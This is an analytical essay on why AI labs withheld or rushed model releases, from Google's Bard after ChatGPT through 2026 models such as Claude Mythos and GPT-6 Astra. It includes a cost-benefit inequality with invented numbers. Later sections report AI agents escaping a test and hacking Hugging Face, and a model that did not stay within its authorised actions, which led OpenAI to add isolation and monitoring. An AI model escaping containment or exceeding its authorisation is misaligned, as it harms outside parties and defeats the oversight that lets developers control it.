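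More than a dozen of the employees traced the decline to events before ChatGPT, when the leaders of the ethical AI team left, Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021. Two others said that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. Some staff thought that Google had checked Bard enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors, and the company said responsible AI remained a top priority. People who are unhappy with their employer are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the 18 accounts may exaggerate how common the discontent was.

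Some employees thought the old system had hurt Google too. One former employee recalled that before the code red, engineers could hardly get access to the company's most advanced models and often tested ideas on other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager for Google's chatbot, saw "some positive changes" from the pressure.

### The release decision as an inequality

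The previous section's condition for a launch compared the expected gain with the expected losses. It left out what a company might gain by waiting. A company that can wait should release a model only if

$$G - (pL + S) > W.$$

The terms on the left mean the same as before, and *W* is the value of waiting. It is positive if the company can improve the model in the meantime without losing much, and negative if users leave while it waits. The numbers below are invented.

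| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *G*, gain from releasing now | 10 | 20 |
| *pL*, expected loss from a scandal | 0.1 × 120 = 12 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 |
| *S*, search income lost to its own chatbot | 5 | 2 |
| *G* − (*pL* + *S*) | −7 | 12 |
| *W*, value of waiting | 4 | −4 |
| Decision | Wait | Release |

With these numbers, no single change would have been enough. Raising *G* to 20 on its own gives 3, still below the 4 points from waiting. Most pairs of changes, such as a higher *G* with a lower *L*, would have been enough, though different numbers would give a different answer.

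ChatGPT raised *G* because it proved there was demand for chatbots. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, Pichai later told Fast Company that he had realised the technology would spread sooner and faster than Google expected. Dean similarly admitted that Google had underestimated the uses of a chatbot.

*L*, the damage from a scandal, may not have fallen as quickly. In April 2023 Pichai said on television, "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem" (Murray 2023). By then, false answers were a fault that Bard shared with every other chatbot. But when Alphabet's shares fell, ChatGPT had already been making mistakes in public for ten weeks, so investors seem to have held Google to a higher standard at first. Google still opened Bard six weeks later, either because it expected the next mistake to do less damage or because the other terms had changed enough to outweigh the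 danger.

*S* fell even though ChatGPT and Bing threatened search advertising more than anything Google had built, because *S* counts only income that Google would keep if it held its own chatbot back. Once people could ask ChatGPT instead of searching, Google would lose some clicks whether or not it released a chatbot. Google also kept Bard on a separate website, as a complement to Search, so it did not replace the results pages that carried advertisements.

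The same threat lowered *W*. On the day of the Bing event, Microsoft told investors in its *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023) that search advertising made up about 40% of a digital advertising market worth over half a trillion dollars. It estimated that each percentage point of the search market it gained would bring in $2 billion in revenue. Ten points would bring in $20 billion, more than Microsoft's advertising revenue over the previous year and about 7% of Alphabet's revenue for 2022.

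Microsoft had much less search income at risk than Google (a small *S* in the inequality) and could gain users from it, which helps explain why Microsoft moved first. Its executives told investors that users of the new Bing might see fewer advertisements and that each answer would cost more to produce, but that new users would still add to profits. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that having a small share of the market made it easier to experiment.

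A company without a search business can react this way too. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman declared his own "code red" in December 2025, when Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT.

Anthropic had no search income to lose and a much less famous brand, so its *S* was zero and its *L* was small. If its leaders' account is right, most of its *W* was the value it placed on not starting a race. Suppose *G* was 6, *pL* was 1 and *W* was 8. Anthropic waits, because 6 − 1 = 5 is less than 8. If another company then starts the race and *W* drops to 1, Anthropic releases Claude even if demand hasn't changed.

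By the usual accounts, Anthropic opened Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Businesses could apply for access, and Anthropic's website opened to consumers in the United States and Britain in July. The timing fits Anthropic's explanation, but the launch date alone can't show which motive mattered more. A company interested only in revenue might have launched on the same date, because ChatGPT had also raised *G*. With *G* at 12 and *W* still at 8, the left side would be 11, enough for a release.

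### Better training, existing plans and investors

The main technical alternative explanation is that RLHF had finally made chatbots usable, so several companies launched them at about the same time. Pichai's later remark that LaMDA had not had enough RLHF supports this. Hsiao and Collins also mention human feedback as one of the ways Google improved Bard.

RLHF was probably necessary for a good public chatbot, but it doesn't explain the timing well. Anthropic had used the method throughout 2022 and still held Claude back, and Google could have adopted it sooner. Bard may well have been better in March 2023 than LaMDA had been in November, but Google had also lowered its standard. If Bard had met the old standard, the company would not have needed to lower the required fairness score or release the chatbot over its reviewers' objections.

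Google may also have already been planning a wider release. It had opened AI Test Kitchen to small groups in August 2022, had been testing AI answers in search since early that year, and, according to Blake Lemoine, had considered releasing LaMDA in May. At the December staff meeting, Dean spoke of real products rather than research, though he had a reason to promise products because employees were worried.

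At a conference in October 2025, Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google might have launched its chatbot a few months later, Ta Nea reports. He said Google had delayed because a faulty product could hurt its reputation, and he credited OpenAI for going first. He also said the code red was a recognition that the competition had changed, not panic. In 2026, according to Free Press Journal, he put more weight on quality and compared the chatbot to YouTube, where arriving late had worked out.

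It isn't clear when Pichai's "few months" begin. If he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, he was describing roughly the date Bard opened, and ChatGPT would hardly have changed anything. If he was counting from Bard's opening, ChatGPT brought the launch forward from perhaps the second half of 2023. The second reading fits the evidence better, because a company whose chatbot was already on schedule would have had less need to reassign teams across several departments or set a 100-day deadline. Nemade's view of what Google would have done implies an even later date, and Pichai has a reason to say that a launch was coming anyway.

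Investors are a third possible cause. Google was under growing pressure to compete with Microsoft even before it announced Bard, and a rival had tried to win over Alphabet's shareholders with estimates of what it could take from Google. But the one-day fall in Alphabet's share price in February came after Google had promised to open Bard within weeks, so it can't explain the decision to announce it. Its effect on the March opening is hard to guess, because shareholders who wanted Google to catch up would have favoured speed, while those upset by the telescope mistake would have favoured another month of testing. Investor pressure was also partly a result of ChatGPT's success, so it was more a form of competitive pressure than a separate cause.

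Google's December orders covered image generators as well as chatbots. Demand for image generators was also obvious, since DALL-E already had more than 3 million users, according to Grant and Metz. Yet Google took far longer to open Imagen, which did not compete with search. A rival's success was therefore not enough by itself to produce a quick release.

Internal documents could help decide between these explanations better than more interviews could. A launch plan for a LaMDA chatbot dated before 30 November 2022 would show how much of the schedule already existed. If Google had scored the same chatbot on the same safety tests in November and March, the results would show how much Bard had improved and how far Google had lowered the pass mark. Minutes of the meeting where senior leaders approved Bard might show whether they discussed lost users, the share price or the quality of the answers.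 For Anthropic, the most useful document would be a 2022 plan stating the conditions for releasing Claude. No such records are public.

### Did the delays collapse?

After ChatGPT, the long delays between announcement and release largely disappeared for chatbot products. This was much less true of the models that Google had been withholding.

On 14 March 2023, Huffman and Woodward (2023) announced in *PaLM API & MakerSuite* that Google would let developers build on its large language models. Access began as a private preview for selected developers (ETCentric, *Google’s PaLM API, MakerSuite Coming to Select Developers*), who got an "efficient" model (Tech Newsday, *Google introduces PaLM API and Makersuite prototyping tool*, 2023). No general release of the full 540-billion-parameter PaLM is known. On 11 May, Google moved the API into public preview with a new model, PaLM 2. *PaLM API & MakerSuite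 moving into public preview* (James and Tokumine, 2023) describes PaLM 2 as better at reasoning and writing code, with extra training to follow instructions.

Each delay in the table runs from the announcement, or from the end of training for Claude and GPT-4. Entries without a source use dates from earlier sections or commonly reported dates.

| Model | Starting point | What opened, and to whom | Delay | Source |
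|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Announced May 2021 | A smaller version, in Bard, to people who signed up in two countries | 22 months | Hsiao and Collins |
| PaLM | Announced April 2022 | A more efficient version, to selected developers | 11 months | Huffman and Woodward; Tech Newsday |
| Imagen | Announced May 2022 | A later version, to US users of an experimental search service | 17 months | |
| Claude | Trained by spring or August 2022 | A version of Claude, to businesses that applied | 6 to 12 months | |
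| GPT-4 | Trained by August 2022 | GPT-4, to subscribers and some developers | 7 months | |
| PaLM 2 | Announced 10 May 2023 | PaLM 2, to developers | 1 day | James and Tokumine |

Only PaLM 2 had a very short delay before release. ChatGPT at most shortened the long waits for LaMDA, PaLM and Imagen, and the public received smaller or later versions of those models.

Google said it chose a much smaller version of LaMDA for Bard because it needed less computing power and could serve more people. On Microsoft's investor call, an analyst mentioned OpenAI's estimate that a ChatGPT answer cost a couple of cents. At two cents each, answering all of the roughly 10 billion searches people make every day would cost $73 billion a year, about a quarter of Alphabet's 2022 revenue. A smaller model would have cost much less.

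That saving lowered Bard's quality. In the school mathematics tests described earlier, PaLM and GPT-3.5 did about equally well, and even the largest LaMDA scored more than 40 points lower. Google had since improved the small LaMDA used in Bard, but probably not enough to close the gap. In March 2023, Bard was therefore probably worse at arithmetic than ChatGPT, although Google had a model about as good as ChatGPT's that it wasn't using for Bard. By the usual accounts, Google moved Bard to a version of PaLM in April and to PaLM 2 in May.

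Bard ended Google's refusal to offer the public a general chatbot, but it didn't use Google's best model or surpass the models already available to the public. The one-day delay between PaLM 2's announcement and release may also make the change in Google's practice look larger than it was. Google announced LaMDA and PaLM when it had research to publish, and PaLM 2 when it had a product to sell. The date PaLM 2 finished training isn't public, so Google may have had the model for months before announcing it.

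## Did release delays stay short after 2023?

Developers now often open a new language model to paying users on the day they announce it, but they have started holding back their strongest models again. In 2026 Anthropic gave only approved organisations access to its Mythos models. OpenAI shelved one model after safety tests and published hundreds of mathematical papers produced by another model, which outsiders could not try. Both companies faced much stronger competition than Google had before ChatGPT.

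### Release lags from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI disclosed when it finished training GPT-4, but no such date is known for the later models discussed here. Their release delays are therefore counted from the first public announcement or test result, which may make them look shorter than they were.

By the usual accounts, Google announced Gemini 1.0 in May 2023, while it was still training the model. It put the middle-sized version into Bard that December and made the largest one available in February 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI published test results for o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and released o3 the following April. The released version reportedly differed from the one used for the December results.

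In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder reports that former medallists graded its proofs, and that critics complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about the model's design, training data and cost. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a remark from the time that people at companies like OpenAI "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". This result was an exception, because the techniques were so new that it surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers.

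Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but chose not to make it generally available, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions by "an internal version of Astra" to ten old mathematical problems (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that subscribers and developers were to get access within days.

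Five days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal model's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the company's mathematics model was still unreleased on 24 November. By contrast, OpenAI opened GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers and developers on 17 November, the day it announced the model, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

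Rows without a source in the table give commonly reported dates.

| Model | Start date | General access | Release lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | May 2023, announced during training | December 2023; largest version February 2024 | 7 to 9 months | |
| o3 | December 2024, test results | April 2025 | 4 months | |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025, competition result | None known | No end date | The Decoder |
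| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, announced | None known | Over 7 months so far | InfoQ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026, mathematical results | September 2026 | About 5 weeks | Willison; Axios |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 8 September 2026, Navier–Stokes proof | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 11 weeks | OpenAI; Mills |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026, announced | The same day | None | Rojas |

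The lag of zero for GPT-6.2 Astra mostly reflects when OpenAI chose to announce it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's internal deployment, so staff had probably been using it before the launch. If OpenAI had published a mathematical result from it in September, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in August, its lag would have been two months.

### Who could use Claude Mythos

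Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was good at hacking. The company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Attackers and defenders look for the same weaknesses, and Anthropic wanted to give the defenders a head start. It gave them access through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

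Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a log of later changes. The company extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, which would bring the total to roughly 200. It gave a successor, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners, then had to withdraw it. After the US government lifted export controls on the model, Anthropic restored access for some American organisations. No government is known to have decided who could use Meena, LaMDA or the early Claude.

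The public did get a version of a later Mythos model. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 has been publicly available since 1 September 2026. It refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models, while Mythos 5.1 answers more of them for vetted users.

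Anthropic was therefore withholding only certain uses of the model. Google had also restricted uses when it let testers talk to LaMDA only about dogs, but it blocked everything except a few harmless subjects, while Anthropic allowed most uses and blocked a few risky ones. Fable 5.1 was probably as good as Mythos 5.1 for help with a letter or a spreadsheet, but a security researcher without Anthropic's approval still couldn't get a good deal of the help that Mythos 5.1 offered.

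### The model OpenAI shelved and the one behind its proofs

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced a replacement in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. By the company's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It isn't clear how much of GPT-6.1 Astra went into the new model.

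The model behind OpenAI's mathematics is harder to identify because the company has not named it. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model, covering 372 groups of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that mathematicians had not independently verified many of the results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's computing, so OpenAI probably did not withhold the model simply because it cost too much to run, although the average may leave out failed attempts. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date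 and named no particular danger.

### Offensive chatbots and models that hack

The reasons for withholding models changed after 2022. Google had worried about offensive replies, false answers and its reputation, and Anthropic says it had feared starting a race. In 2026 the main concerns were that people would use the models to break into computers, or that the models would do it themselves.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later.

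Withholding a model therefore protected the public less than it had in 2022. An agent that escapes from a test can harm people who have never heard of it, whereas LaMDA could insult only people who had access to it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the attack to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. The debate, which had been almost entirely about release in 2022, now also covered what companies could safely train and use themselves.

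OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this was the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's release specifically because of its hacking ability.

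These explanations are easier to believe than Anthropic's account of 2022, because the companies gave them while holding the models back. The companies still had something to gain, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI's concern about its agents is based on a real attack on another company, and such an attack is expensive and embarrassing, so advertising is a less likely motive.

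### Why competition did not force a full release

Competitors had similar systems in both periods. In 2022 OpenAI already offered developers a model that reasoned about as well as PaLM, so withholding PaLM could not keep such abilities from the public. In 2026 competitors were withholding models too. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserved the versions of their models that were best at hacking for vetted users. Businesses could buy only versions somewhat less capable than what the developers knew their models could do.

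The companies also had comparable mathematical systems. Anthropic and Google both reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of an unreleased Anthropic research model. No published test shows whether that model was better than OpenAI's, but neither company could assume it was far ahead.

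Competition does not always force companies to release their best models. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work even though the lead was changing hands quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Google had fallen behind again within a year of the gains that prompted OpenAI's "code red". Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, maintained that it had no need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies' releases on different schedules.

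A developer in 2026 could also release a model with its most dangerous uses blocked, an option that the earlier inequality left out. The developer then chooses the largest of three values:

$$G_f - p_f L, \qquad G_r - p_r L, \qquad W.$$

The letters mean the same as before, except that a disaster replaces the scandal. The subscript *f* stands for the full model and *r* for the restricted one. There is no term for lost search income because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic depended on a search engine. Suppose the full model would bring in 20 and has a 10% chance of causing damage of 200. The restricted model would bring in 16 and has a 2% chance of causing the same damage. Waiting is worth −4 because customers leave. The full release is then worth 20 − 20 = 0 and the restricted one 16 − 4 = 12. The company would rather release the full model than wait, but it does best by selling the restricted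 version, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1.

GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI shelved the whole model. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it probably lost few customers by skipping one version. Google, by contrast, had no chatbot to offer when ChatGPT appeared. A company seems to face the most competitive pressure to release a model when it has nothing comparable to sell, and much less when its second-best model is still competitive.

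Competition may still have kept the delays short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after saying it could not rule out critical abilities, and it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of reports that the company had shelved that model. The delays may instead have lasted as long as the safety work took. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits first, while OpenAI told her that its new safety requirements could slow releases. More than two dozen people described the debates inside the two companies. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

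### What outsiders could learn about withheld models

In 2022 Google kept PaLM private but published its size, training compute and the amount of text used to train it. In 2026 developers disclosed more about their models' risks and less about how they had built them. Anthropic published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview's abilities, its first for a model it was not selling. An independent panel of mathematicians set up by OpenAI urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind each mathematical result. In October OpenAI published estimates of the compute, but not the model's name or the prompts.

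Outsiders can still check some of the mathematics, because OpenAI wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. If the Lean version states the problem correctly, the proof holds no matter who produced it or how. Nobody could check Meena's conversation scores this way. However, a correct proof does not show how often the model fails. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison complained that it had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. The October release was somewhat more informative because it included figures on attempts.

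OpenAI went further on 22 November. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist published internal measurements of how well its models predict text, although he acknowledged that they would help competitors. He wanted developers to agree on limits based on such figures. The scores are log-perplexities, the logarithms of the measure Google used for Meena, and lower is better. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the point at which models began regularly solving old mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms,

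$$e^{0.99} \approx 2.7 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{0.76} \approx 2.1,$$

so the newer model was about as uncertain as an even choice among 2.1 tokens, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The graph lets outsiders estimate how far the company's private model is ahead of its public one, which they could not do for GPT-4 in 2022. They cannot compare companies this way because no other developer has published such figures, and differences in training text and tokenization would make a comparison difficult anyway. Perplexity also does not capture improvements from later training in reasoning.

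### Google's tighter publication rules

Google became more secretive about research as it launched products faster. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told staff that February that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. Two years later, the Financial Times described stricter rules at Google DeepMind, formed by merging DeepMind with Google's own AI group. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

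DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that Google had held back work that made its own models look weak and work that exposed flaws in OpenAI's. Outsiders would then see a flattering selection of results, and see it late. Google reportedly replied that it remained committed to research and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

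The stricter publication rules may have led staff to leave Google. Fortune (2026) reports that by August 2026 DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly twelve. The analysts who compiled the figures suggested that the rules had made DeepMind less attractive. But Google's models had also fallen behind by then, and a quarter of those who left went to Anthropic, so they may have left to work on stronger models.

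This secrecy predates ChatGPT, since DeepMind had already waited a year to describe Gopher. In 2022, however, Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting let any developer use the method to get better answers from OpenAI's public models. A six-month embargo like the one of 2025 would have delayed this, unless someone else had found the method first. Consumers now get Google's new models much sooner than they got LaMDA, but outside researchers may wait longer to learn how to improve their own models.
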